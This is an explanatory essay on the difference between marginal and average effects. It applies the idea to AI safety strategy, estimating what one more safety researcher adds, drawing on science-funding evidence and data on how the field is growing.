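# Marginal and average effects in arguments about AI safety strategy

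## What is the difference between a marginal and an average effect, and how are they confused?

The marginal effect of something is what one more unit of it adds to the units already in place. The average effect is the total effect of all the units divided by their number. The two can differ greatly. A town's fifth fire engine adds much less than its first did, so the average over all five is a poor guide to whether the town should buy a sixth.

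Many strategy disputes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, concern additions of this sort. A donor considers paying for one more researcher, a graduate considers a job at an AI company, or a legislature considers a delay in development or a new legal limit. They mostly have to rely on records of what researchers, companies or rules have done so far, which give an average effect. But their decisions depend on the marginal effect, which is the effect of the addition. Estimating the marginal effect from the average requires an assumption about how results grow with effort, and it is easy to make that assumption without noticing.

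### Definitions and a worked example

Let V(n) be the total effect of n people working on a problem, measured in whatever unit suits the work. The average effect is V(n)/n, and the marginal effect of one more person is V(n+1) − V(n). If k people join at once, they add V(n+k) − V(n). In general, this equals neither k times the average effect nor k times the marginal effect, so the effect of a large change has to be calculated separately.

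If a group's output is the square root of its headcount, 100 people produce 10 units, an average of 0.1 each. The 101st person raises the total to about 10.05, adding 0.05, which is half the average. Doubling the group to 200 people raises output to about 14.14 units, so the second hundred add 4.14. Multiplying the average by 100 gives a forecast of 10, more than twice the true gain. Multiplying the marginal effect by 100 gives 5, which is closer but still about a fifth too high, because each new person adds less than the one before, down to 0.035 for the 200th.

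Economists connect the two quantities through the elasticity, the percentage by which the total grows when the input grows by one per cent. In a group of 100, one more person is an increase of one per cent. The total goes from 10 to 10.05, an increase of half a per cent, so the elasticity is 0.5. The same reasoning works for any group. One more person raises the headcount by the fraction 1/n and raises the total by the marginal effect divided by V(n). Dividing the growth of the total by the growth of the headcount gives the marginal effect times n/V(n), which is the marginal effect over the average effect. Hence:

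marginal effect = elasticity × average effect

The equation is exact for very small steps and close enough for adding one person to a hundred. It is useful because anyone who knows the total and the headcount can work out the average, and then needs only the elasticity to find the marginal effect. The next unit adds less than the average when the elasticity is below 1 and more when it is above 1. The effective altruism movement looks for the most useful ways to give money and time, and its reference page *Thinking at the margin*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, treats an elasticity below 1 as the normal case.

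The marginal and average effects are equal at every size only when each unit adds the same amount, starting with the first. CORE Econ's *Production functions*, part of an introductory economics textbook, gives the example of a call centre where each worker handles 50 calls a shift. Ten workers handle 500 calls and twelve handle 600, so the manager can use the average to predict the effect of any change in staffing. Fixed overhead is enough to make the two effects differ. If the first ten people in an office only keep the place running and each person after them adds one unit of output, the marginal effect stays at 1 after the tenth person, but the average at 20 people is 0.5.

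### Three curves

The square-root group has diminishing returns: each further person adds less than the one before.

| People | Total | Average | Next person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 14.14 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Marginal effects often shrink because some other input stays fixed. CORE Econ describes a farmer, Angela, who gets 17 bushels of grain from her first hour of work a day, 7 more from the second and 5 more from the third. She works as well in the third hour as in the first, but on the same plot of land.

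In other kinds of work, total output grows slowly with the first few people, faster as more people join, specialise and share equipment, and slowly again once the best tasks are taken. The total follows an S-shaped curve. The figures below use the formula V(n) = 20n²/(n² + 10,000), chosen so that 100 people again produce 10 units.

| People | Total | Average | Next person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
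| 25 | 1.18 | 0.047 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 18.8 | 0.047 | 0.006 |

The next person adds nearly twice the average at 25 people, where returns are increasing, but less than half the average at 200. The marginal and average effects are equal at 100 people, where the average peaks. Even there, using either one to estimate the effect of doubling the group gives a gain of 10, when the actual gain is 6.

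The third curve is a single step. Nothing happens until the hundredth person arrives, and nothing more happens afterwards.

| People | Total | Average | Next person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |

*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes a small example of such a threshold effect. A farmer has to move a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person but just light enough for two. The first worker to arrive has a marginal product of zero and the second has a marginal product of one lump moved, although the job needs both equally. If the farmer concluded from the first worker that anyone she hired would have a marginal product of zero, she would hire nobody and the lump would stay in her field.

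All three curves pass through the point where 100 people have produced 10 units, so the average is 0.1 units per person on each. But the next person adds 0.05 units on the first curve, 0.1 on the second and nothing on the third, and doubling the group adds 4.14, 6 and nothing respectively. An observer who knows only this point can't tell which curve applies, however carefully they measure the average. They also need a second point or some knowledge of how the work gets done.

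### Four errors

Someone who has made 20 slides in four hours, an average of five an hour, may plan on making another five in the fifth hour. In a CORE Econ exercise, the fifth hour produces only two. The planner has mistaken the average output per hour for the marginal output of the next hour, though the mistake does little harm when the output is slides.

The gap between marginal and average effects can be large in medical screening. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, describes a case that Duncan Neuhauser and Ann Lewicki published in 1975, when the American Cancer Society recommended six successive stool tests for colon cancer. In a population of 10,000 with 72 cancers, a test that catches eleven cancers in twelve finds 66 on the first round, 5.5 on the second and about 0.0003 on the sixth. All six rounds cost $175,749, or $2,441 per cancer found. The sixth round alone costs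 $12,494, or about $47 million per cancer found. The calculation assumes that a cancer missed once is no harder to find the next time. If some tumours seldom bleed, more of them would remain for the later rounds, and the $47 million figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. But the average of $2,441 would still not be evidence for the sixth test, because the first test finds nearly all the cancers. According to Baker, the society reduced the number of tests it recommended after the article came out.

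Even people who know the theory run into the same difficulty when they evaluate charities. *EA Concept*, an introductory page on thinking at the margin, explains that the charity evaluator GiveWell wants to know how much good the next donation will do, not how much the average one does. Côté and Steuwer find that effective altruists often divide a programme's total benefit by its total cost and use the result, which is an average return, to forecast the effect of the next dollar, subject to the charity's room for more funding. A better method, also in use, compares the most recent change in benefits with the most recent change in costs. Côté and Steuwer accept that past returns can guide donors where benefits grow smoothly with spending, as with handing out bednets, but object to using them where benefits come in lumps.

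A second error is to judge a large change by multiplying a correct marginal effect. Angela harvests 40.6 bushels when she works six hours, and her sixth hour adds 3.3 of them. If she assumes that six more hours would each add 3.3 bushels, she expects a total of 60.4. CORE Econ's table gives 54 for a twelve-hour day, so she has overestimated her gain by nearly half. If she also values each of her first six hours at 3.3 bushels, she expects to lose 19.8 bushels by not working at all, when she would lose all 40.6. Under diminishing returns, multiplying a marginal effect therefore overstates the gains from large expansions and understates the losses from large cuts.

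A third mistake is to conclude from a small marginal effect that the total effect is small. The old puzzle of water and diamonds shows why this is wrong. People die without water and live well without diamonds, yet a diamond costs far more than a gallon of water. *EA Concept* gives the usual explanation. Water is enormously valuable, both in total and per gallon on average, but people in rich countries have so much of it that one more gallon hardly matters to them. Diamonds are scarce, so one more still fetches a high price. A low price for water therefore doesn't mean that a city could do without its waterworks. Similarly, in the square-root table, the next person adds least at 400 people, where the total is highest. Someone who took the figure of 0.025 to mean that the group was achieving little, and closed it down, would lose 20 units.

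The fourth error concerns the baseline, the state of the world against which people measure an addition, including what others will do. Suppose a dinner guest leaves her loaf of bread at home because she feels sure somebody else is bringing one. If the other guests reason the same way, there is no bread. She was right that a second loaf would add little, but hers would have been the first. *EAs forgot what marginal means*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about debates on AI. It says that people call a particular future inevitable and then work out what would help most as if it had already arrived, which it considers speculation rather than thinking at the margin.

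How much this matters depends on the curve. In the square-root group, a newcomer who expects 400 colleagues would predict adding 0.025, but with only 25 colleagues the true figure is 0.099, about four times as much. The forum post goes a little too far if it means that people should measure only from the present, because someone who starts training today will join a group whose size nobody yet knows and so needs some forecast. The mistake is to treat a single forecast as certain. If 25 and 400 colleagues are equally likely, the newcomer's expected contribution is the mean of 0.099 and 0.025, which is 0.062. Using the average group size, about 212, gives 0.034, little more than half of that. Calculating the marginal effect for each plausible baseline and then averaging the results is better.

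### Evidence that people use the wrong quantity

Electricity bills are a good test of whether people attend to margins, because many utilities charge more per unit as a household uses more. Suppose a household uses 20 kilowatt-hours, paying 10 cents for each of the first ten and 20 cents for each of the next ten. Its bill is $3, an average of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but using one less would save 20 cents. The household should use the 20-cent figure when deciding whether to switch off a heater.

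Ito (2014), in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?*, found a place where marginal and average prices moved in different directions. In Orange County, California, the border between two power companies, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, runs through six cities. It dates from the 1940s, before the city limits existed. Households cannot choose their supplier, and those on either side of the border had similar incomes, homes and electricity use. From 2001 both companies charged in five price tiers, which they revised at different times and by different amounts. Ito obtained the monthly bills of 40,729 households that stayed at the same address from 1999 to 2007.

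If households went by the marginal price, many would stop just short of the point where a higher rate begins. Ito found no such clustering in any year, even at a step where the price rose by more than 80 per cent. That could mean that households ignore prices, so Ito compared changes in use across the border. In 2002, 2003 and 2007, for households on the fourth step, the marginal price on the San Diego company's side had fallen relative to the other side since 1999, while the average price had risen. Households on the San Diego company's side cut their use by more than their neighbours did, which is what a response to the average price would produce. In a regression on all the bills with both prices included, a one per cent rise in the average price went with a fall in use of about 0.05 per cent, and the marginal price had no detectable effect. The price that a well-informed household would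 go by if it could not predict its exact use for the month also had no detectable effect once the regression included the average price.

The confusion defeated the purpose of the tariff, which regulators defend as a way to save energy because heavy users face a high price for each extra unit. Ito used the 2007 bills of Southern California Edison's customers to simulate consumption under the five steps and under a single flat rate. In the simulation, the steps would have cut total consumption by 2.33 per cent if customers had responded to the marginal price. Because customers responded to the average price, the steps instead raised consumption by 0.27 per cent. Light users saw a lower price and used more, while heavy users saw their average price rise only modestly. The 2.33 per cent figure rests on the assumption that customers who understood the marginal price would react to it as strongly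 as they now react to the average.

People also confuse the two when they estimate income tax. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, paid people for accurate forecasts of the tax due under the US federal schedule. By their preferred estimate, 43 per cent of people apply their average tax rate as though it held at every income. *Misunderstanding nonlinear prices*, a study of electricity customers in British Columbia, identifies consumers who make the opposite mistake and take the marginal price to be the average price, as if the rate for their last unit applied to the whole bill.

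Ito thinks it can be quite rational for the Californian households to use the average price as an approximation, given a median bill of $60. A customer can work out the average price from the amount due and the quantity used, which are both on the bill. To find the marginal price, the customer has to understand the rate schedule and keep track of the meter through the month. None of these studies looked at people who plan research or write laws, and such people may do better. But for them too, totals and headcounts are easier to find than the effect of the next unit, and they have more to lose by getting it wrong.

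### What the AI debates need

Five debates in AI safety each depend on a particular one of these quantities. The value of an extra safety researcher is a marginal effect, measured against a baseline that includes whoever would otherwise have done the work. The growth of the whole field is a large change, and neither the average effect of researchers so far nor the effect of the next one can be substituted for its effect. People arguing about taking part in AI companies need to know the risk that one more company or employee adds, which depends on how competitors would respond. The value of a pause depends on what the extra months contribute when they come. A long pause is another large change, and its last month may be worth more or less than its first. Compute thresholds are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A legislator who wants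 to move a threshold needs to know what would change for the models between the old threshold and the new one, not the average risk of all the models above the threshold.

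## How much does one more safety researcher reduce the risk?

In 2022 Jordan Taylor, a PhD student in quantum simulation who was considering a career in AI safety, posted a table on the Effective Altruism Forum. It gave the expected value of such a career under different opinions about AI and the long-term future. Taylor concluded that the work would look enormously valuable unless the reader held a rather specific combination of confident beliefs.

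To estimate a single researcher's effect from that of the whole field, Taylor supposed that AI systems would be misaligned by default, meaning that they would pursue goals their makers did not intend. Taylor gave the research community a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where safety work plausibly mattered, and divided this by the expected number of people in the field. For a field of 1,000, each person's share is 0.01 percentage points.

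A commenter replied that this was an average, and that the next researcher would probably add less. If 500 people have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people have, the first 500 contribute most of that chance. The commenter suggested assuming instead that, over some range, each doubling of the field's cumulative quality-adjusted effort removes some percentage of the risk.

Taylor agreed and added a marginal correction factor to the spreadsheet behind the table. The factor integrates an exponentially decaying function from N researchers to N+1. Users set the rate of decay by estimating how much half the community would have achieved, as a percentage of what the whole community did. If the function represents what each successive researcher adds, an estimate of 60 per cent means that the next researcher is worth 65 per cent of the average. This falls to 27 per cent for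 an estimate of 75 per cent, and to about 5 per cent for an estimate of 90 per cent.

### Counting in doublings

To illustrate the commenter's proposal, suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers, starting from one, cuts the risk by one percentage point. Reaching 1,000 researchers takes about ten doublings, so the field has cut the risk by about 10 points, an average of 0.01 points per person, the same as in Taylor's division. But the 1,001st researcher is only a small fraction of the next doubling, and cuts the risk by 0.00144 points, about a seventh of the average.

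The ratio follows from the formula for the curve. If each doubling is worth c points, then V(n) = c × ln(n)/ln(2). The average effect is c × ln(n)/(n × ln(2)), and one more person adds very nearly c/(n × ln(2)). Dividing the marginal effect by the average leaves

marginal effect / average effect = 1/ln(n)

which is also the elasticity. The value of a doubling cancels out, so an optimist and a pessimist about safety research should make the same proportional correction.

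| Researchers | Total (points) | Average | Next researcher adds | Marginal / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.066 | 0.0144 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.010 | 0.00144 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0013 | 0.000144 | 0.11 |

The marginal effect in this table depends less on assumptions about the field's early years than the average does. Suppose the doubling rule holds only from 100 researchers upwards, and the first 100 achieved nothing. The total at 1,000 is then 3.3 points and the average is 0.0033, but the next researcher still adds 0.00144, which is now 43 per cent of the average. Someone who believes in a point per doubling at the field's present size can work out what the next researcher adds without knowing what the early ones achieved, while someone who starts from an average needs to know that too.

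The choice of curve also matters, even among people who agree on how much half as many researchers would achieve. On the doubling curve, which is logarithmic, 500 researchers achieve 90 per cent of what 1,000 do, and the next researcher is worth 14 per cent of the average. Entering the same 90 per cent into Taylor's correction, which assumes exponential decay, gives only 5 per cent, because exponentially decaying contributions soon shrink to almost nothing, while logarithmic ones shrink far more slowly.

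The commenter nevertheless expected the corrected results to be only a bit smaller than Taylor's, if one more doubling removed 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining risk. This is roughly right. If disaster is certain at one unit of effort and each doubling removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk, the first 1,000 units remove 40 per cent of the risk and the next unit removes 0.0044 percentage points. At 10 per cent per doubling, the first 1,000 units remove 65 per cent and the next removes 0.0053 points. Both figures for the next unit are about half of Taylor's 0.01. In each case the next unit removes much less risk than the average unit, but the average is higher than Taylor's because the total reduction is four to six times the 10 points that Taylor assumed. Correcting the division while keeping the total at 10 points would have cut Taylor's figure to a seventh.

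The commenter also spoke of cumulative effort rather than current headcount. Suppose 1,000 researchers have built up 4,000 researcher-years and will work for another six years, bringing the total to 10,000. A newcomer who joins for those six years adds 0.06 per cent to the total, whereas adding one person to a headcount of 1,000 increases it by 0.1 per cent. At one point per doubling, using cumulative effort lowers the newcomer's contribution from 0.00144 points to 0.00087. But old work can lose its value if it concerned kinds of AI system that nobody builds any more. If half of the first 4,000 researcher-years no longer count, the newcomer's contribution rises to 0.0011 points.

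### Why returns might be logarithmic

The comment gave no argument for doublings, but Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, an essay from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives one for any field that contains many disparate problems. He calls it the law of logarithmic returns. It assumes that the problems' difficulty ranges fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

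Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100, and that researchers do the easiest first. The easy group takes about 10 researcher-years, the medium group 100 and the hard group 1,000. If difficulty and value are unrelated, each group yields about the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before, so total benefit grows with the logarithm of effort.

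Researchers don't work strictly in order of difficulty, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extremes. People who knew everything about the problems would start with those that had the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. That ratio also ranges over several orders of magnitude, so the same argument applies. People who knew nothing would work on all the problems at once, and returns would fall a little more slowly. In a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, the marginal return at 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter of what it was at 200. It would be a fifth if returns were logarithmic. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of the logarithmic 2, because few problems remain and all the effort goes into them. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the discrepancy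 comes from the model, since in most real fields the number of open questions grows as people work on them.

He leaves the comparison with real data to a companion post, and warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety may well be near its beginning. The assumption that difficulty and value are unrelated is also doubtful for AI safety, because the problems that matter most for preventing a catastrophe could be among the hardest. If each group of problems is ten times as hard as the last and three times as valuable, the elasticity is about a half instead of a seventh. Returns still diminish in that case, and would increase only if value rose faster than difficulty.

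### Problems that need a large team

Another commenter on Taylor's post thought the complaint about averages was quite nitpicky. The field had fewer than 500 people in 2022, so dividing by 500 or 1,000 gave estimates that were, if anything, too low for a newcomer. The commenter's main objection was that nobody knows exactly how talent turns into results, and that increasing returns are easy to imagine. One researcher might be a hundred times better than all the others and still be unable to solve AI safety alone, though a whole organisation might manage it. Or present methods might be so weak that seven doublings of the same sort of work would achieve little, while a hundred times as much talent, organised in the right way, would succeed.

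An S-shaped curve describes this. The table below compares curves that all give 10 points for 1,000 researchers. The midpoint is the number of researchers at which the field achieves half of what it ever could.

| Curve | Next researcher adds | Marginal / average |
|---|---|---|
| One point per doubling | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| S-curve, midpoint at 300 | 0.0017 | 0.17 |
| S-curve, midpoint at 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
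| S-curve, midpoint at 3,000 | 0.018 | 1.8 |

If the field is well past the S-curve's midpoint, the S-curve and the doubling rule give much the same answer. If it is still far short of the midpoint, the next researcher adds nearly twice the average, and Taylor's estimate from dividing by headcount was too low. If the doubling rule and the S-curve with its midpoint at 3,000 are equally likely, the expected marginal effect is the average of the two, 0.0097 points, which is almost exactly what dividing by headcount gives. This agreement is a coincidence that disappears if the midpoint or the probabilities change, but it shows that the first commenter's correction depends on how strong the case for diminishing returns is.

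The commenter's example of a problem that only a large organisation can solve is also weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how large the organisation has to be. Suppose AI safety is a single problem, that work on it brings no benefit until someone solves it, and that solving it takes between 100 and a million researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. The first researcher-year after the thousandth adds about 0.011 percentage points, a little under half the average for the first thousand. Almost every researcher-year will turn out to have made no difference, but people have to decide before they know which one completes the job. Cotton-Barratt argues similarly that the expected return on one problem of unknown difficulty is often roughly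 logarithmic. To expect increasing returns, a person needs some positive reason to think that the necessary scale is well above the present one but not too far off.

### What science funding shows about the shape

Nobody has measured the curve for AI safety, but several groups have used long-running government records of funding and publications to estimate how scientific output grows with money.

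Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, matched 8.1 billion Canadian dollars of grants from 1998 to 2012 with the publications of 12,720 researchers in Québec. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of funding and output. For the number of articles, the slope of this line, which is an elasticity, was 0.25 in health, 0.32 in natural sciences and engineering, and 0.19 in social sciences. If these slopes measured the effect of money, the next dollar would add about a fifth to a third as much as the average dollar has added.

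The slopes change a lot with how the data are handled, however. When Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 outliers from the 3,142 natural scientists and engineers, the slope rose from 0.32 to 0.92 for articles and from 0.24 to 1.22 for highly cited articles. A slope of 1.22 would mean increasing returns. The outliers included the 20 best-funded people in the field, who had on average 40 times as much money as the others and published five times as much. Many were deans and heads of department. They may have lent their names to applications while their co-applicants spent the money and wrote the papers, and Mongeon and colleagues split each grant equally among the applicants. A fifth of the whole sample had no grants. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst who keeps these people has to substitute a small number, and the slope can depend heavily on which number. Mongeon and colleagues recommend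 smaller grants for more researchers, though they say they cannot infer any causal mechanism.

In the United States, officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, ran similar analyses. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018) reviews them. In 2010 Jeremy Berg, who directed one of the institutes, found that average productivity began to fall once an investigator's funding passed $600,000 to $750,000. The correlation between funding and number of papers across individuals was only 0.14. Investigators with one NIH grant published a median of 11.5 articles and those with two published 23.5, but a third grant was associated with a much smaller increase. In 2016 Berg's successor, Jon Lorsch, and colleagues reported that publications rose with funding up to $300,000 and then stopped rising.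 In 2017 Michael Lauer, an NIH deputy director, and colleagues introduced an index of grant support and plotted it against a measure of citations. Based on this, the NIH proposed to cap the support any one scientist could hold, a plan that became known as the Rule of 21.

On a plot with logarithmic scales, returns are diminishing if the slope is below 1, whether or not the line bends. Lauer's team plotted both quantities this way, and Lauer and others took the line's downward bend as evidence of diminishing returns, which a bend alone does not show. Suppose laboratories with 1, 2, 4 and 8 grants produce 1, 3, 8 and 20 units of research. Successive doublings of money multiply output by 3, then 2.7, then 2.5, so the line bends downwards. Yet returns are increasing, because each extra grant adds 2 units at first, then 2.5, then 3. A straight line with a slope of 0.5, by contrast, shows diminishing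 returns without a bend.

Redrawing the plot would not have justified the cap. Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington explains why with a baseball example in Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"* (2017). A team owner notices that relief pitchers who get more chances to protect a lead succeed in a larger share of them. He concludes that his own relievers should pitch more, so he has a couple traded away to give the rest more time. But the manager already gives the best pitchers the most work. The owner is comparing different pitchers, and pitching more will not make a mediocre pitcher great.

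Like the manager, review panels that are any good give more money, on average, to scientists who are better at turning it into research, so the scientists with two grants are a different group from those with one. Berg's medians for the two groups differ by 12 articles. But if the scientists with two grants would have published 16 articles each with only one, their second grants added 7.5 each, and a second grant for someone who now has one might add even less.

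The NIH needed to know how much a scientist's output rises with funding when ability stays fixed, averaged over scientists. It measured how average output rises with funding across different scientists, whose ability changes along with their funding. The two rates are equal if ability and funding are unrelated, as they would be if the NIH gave out grants by lottery. In one of Calling Bullshit's illustrations, moving money from the best-funded laboratory to a middling one reduces total output, because the best-funded laboratory's own output rises over 60 per cent faster with money. The transfer would look like a clear gain if judged by the line across laboratories, which is 2.4 times as steep at the middling laboratory as at the best-funded one. The NIH soon dropped the cap after considerable opposition and set money aside for early-career and mid-career researchers instead.

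One remedy is to compare each scientist's better-funded years with the same scientist's less-funded years. Mairesse and colleagues did this with the grant records of 240 investigators at a small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. They credited a paper to a grant if the grant had paid a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who co-wrote it. Across investigators, ten per cent more funding was associated with 4.4 per cent more papers. Within the same investigator, the figure was 3.3 per cent, so a quarter of the apparent effect of money came from differences between people. The same increase in funding was also associated with a 1.1 per cent fall in the average standing of the journals, measured by their citation rates, so output weighted by journal rose by only about 2.2 per cent. The study found no level of funding at which the number of papers started to fall.

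These figures describe a very select group, and even a comparison within one career can mislead if good years attract grants. Still, they are the best evidence here on the marginal effect of research money, and they suggest an elasticity between a fifth and a third. Other estimates are higher. Mairesse and colleagues cite 0.6 for Italian biotechnology, and Mongeon and colleagues cite 0.75 for a sample of 720 American bioscientists. In a field of 1,000 researchers that has cut the risk by 10 points, an elasticity of a third would mean that the next researcher cuts it by another 0.0033 points. That is more than twice the figure from the doubling rule and a third of the figure from dividing by headcount.

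The number may not apply to AI safety, because the grant studies measure what happens when one scientist gets more money, while an extra safety researcher is an extra person in the field. An investigator has limited time to supervise, which reduces the benefit of the next dollar but need not reduce the benefit of a newcomer with their own ideas. But newcomers can duplicate each other's work, and a study of one laboratory at a time would not detect that. Evidence on headcount is more limited. Bob Grant, in *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate*, reports a University of Sussex analysis of 400 British laboratories, which found that the best size for producing well-cited papers was 10 to 15 members. That could be a limit on how many people one professor can manage, and the field might avoid it by founding more laboratories.

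At least one rough test covers a whole field. The NIH budget rose from $15 billion in 1999 to $26.4 billion in 2003, and according to The Scientist's *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, American laboratories published more biomedical papers afterwards. But so did laboratories in other countries, where budgets had not doubled. Dividing the extra American papers by the extra dollars would therefore credit the budget with growth that was happening anyway. All of these studies also count papers or citations, and ten more papers on AI safety may not reduce the risk.

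### Average people and average effects

Taylor argued that newcomers who have no idea where in the range of ability they will fall should expect to achieve the average for the field. This holds even if a small share of researchers do most of the important work and a typical researcher achieves far less than the average. Such newcomers should treat themselves as a random draw from the field's researchers, and the expected value of a random draw is the mean, which, unlike the median, includes the small chance of being one of the best.

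A 1989 study of tenured staff at Norwegian universities shows how far the median researcher's output can fall below the mean. The most productive fifth wrote half of the output, and the most productive half wrote almost 85 per cent. The less productive half therefore averaged about 0.3 times the mean, and the median researcher produced perhaps two thirds of the mean. The gap would be wider in a field with a few spectacular successes. It is debatable how unequal AI safety researchers' contributions are. The essay *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law* disputes the effective altruism movement's frequent assumption that some ways of doing good are hundreds of times as valuable as others. If researchers differ less than people suppose, the mean and the median are closer together.

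Taylor was right to prefer the mean for someone who really is a random draw. But it doesn't follow that a newcomer's expected contribution equals the average contribution of the people in the field, as Taylor went on to assume. We can use the mean over people to estimate the newcomer's ability, but how much a person of that ability adds depends on how much work others have already done. Under the doubling rule with 1,000 researchers, a newcomer of mean ability adds 0.00144 points, one of median ability adds about 0.001, and one from the less productive half adds 0.0004 on average. The field's average effect is 0.01, so even a newcomer several times as able as the mean would add less than that.

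Most people know something about how their prospects compare with those of a randomly chosen entrant. Another commenter told Taylor that someone with published research and a place on a leading PhD programme can expect to do much better than someone without them, and that such personal fit might matter more than any other factor in the calculation. Taylor amended the post to say that people might learn about their prospects before entering the field by reviewing their own fit.

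### An estimate that starts from the margin

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, built a later estimate on the first commenter's proposal. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted a sceptical figure for someone graduating in 2029, and assumed that a safety career would end when AI matched human abilities in general, which left 3.6 working years. Using the Norwegian figures, Hazem counted each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and the rest at a rate of 0.7, which makes about 1.7 researcher-years out of roughly 15,000 for the field.

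If each doubling of that total removes 5 per cent of the risk, 1.7 researcher-years remove about eight millionths of it. Hazem multiplied this by 30 per cent, to allow for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the same job, which leaves 2.5 millionths. Hazem calls the 30 per cent a judgement call and is least confident about the 5 per cent, whose only source is the comment on Taylor's post.

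The result also depends on the size of the initial risk. Hazem used a 0.75 per cent chance of catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. One of its members replied that the group's estimate in 2022 had been 25 per cent. Hazem could not trace the lower figure, added a correction, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. One such career lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 53 million if the risk is 0.75 per cent, and by about one in 1.6 million if it is 25 per cent. The error in the size of the risk changed the answer 33-fold, far more than the sevenfold gap between the marginal and average effects under the doubling rule.

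Both estimates assume that safety research helps. In the comments on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that the whole difficulty is making one's effect positive, since poor work distracts people and exaggerated claims of progress give false hope. Michael Dickens thinks much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Hazem suggests including the probability of harm in the estimate. If there is a 90 per cent chance that doubling the effort cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by as much, the expected cut is 8 per cent, and every figure for the next researcher falls by a fifth. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected cut is zero. Dickens doubts that adjusting the inputs is the right response, and advises people not to start a career in AI safety until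 they can explain how earlier work did harm and how theirs would avoid it.

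## What changes as the AI safety field grows?

Taylor and Hazem both asked what one person adds to a field of a given size. But a few hundred new people join the field each year, and donors and programme managers often have to decide about a whole cohort at once. To do that, they need to know how many people already work on AI safety, how good the next ones will be, and how the newcomers will affect everyone else's work.

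### How big the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research.

Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40 per cent a year. The curves that McAleese fitted to the data from 2010 to 2025 give only 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest, partly because they include the slow years before 2020. McAleese also assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff, so Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, counts as 30 safety researchers from that year on. This inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI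 in 2015, while the model has about 50. The 40 per cent figure is probably too high, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed.

McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and calls the final number an intuitive guess. The list omits many people in universities and companies who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and it includes few Chinese groups. McAleese counted ten technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there would have said 18. Some entries are too high. McAleese counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years go up whenever the list is revised, and inferred that the true number of technical staff is now 50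 to 100 per cent higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200.

If each doubling of the field is worth the same, the next researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the headcount, so someone who counts only half the field will overestimate that contribution by a factor of two. The undercount doesn't change their estimate of the value of past growth, as long as the earlier and later counts miss the same share of researchers. For example, if the field grew from 600 to 1,200 and they counted 300 and then 600, they would still find one doubling.

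If the fitted rates held for another year, the field added about 280 people and reached 1,400 by late 2026. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by hundreds.

The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the number of safety staff. For the table, a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at the main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), using their titles and abstracts. The last row excludes NeurIPS.

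| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% |

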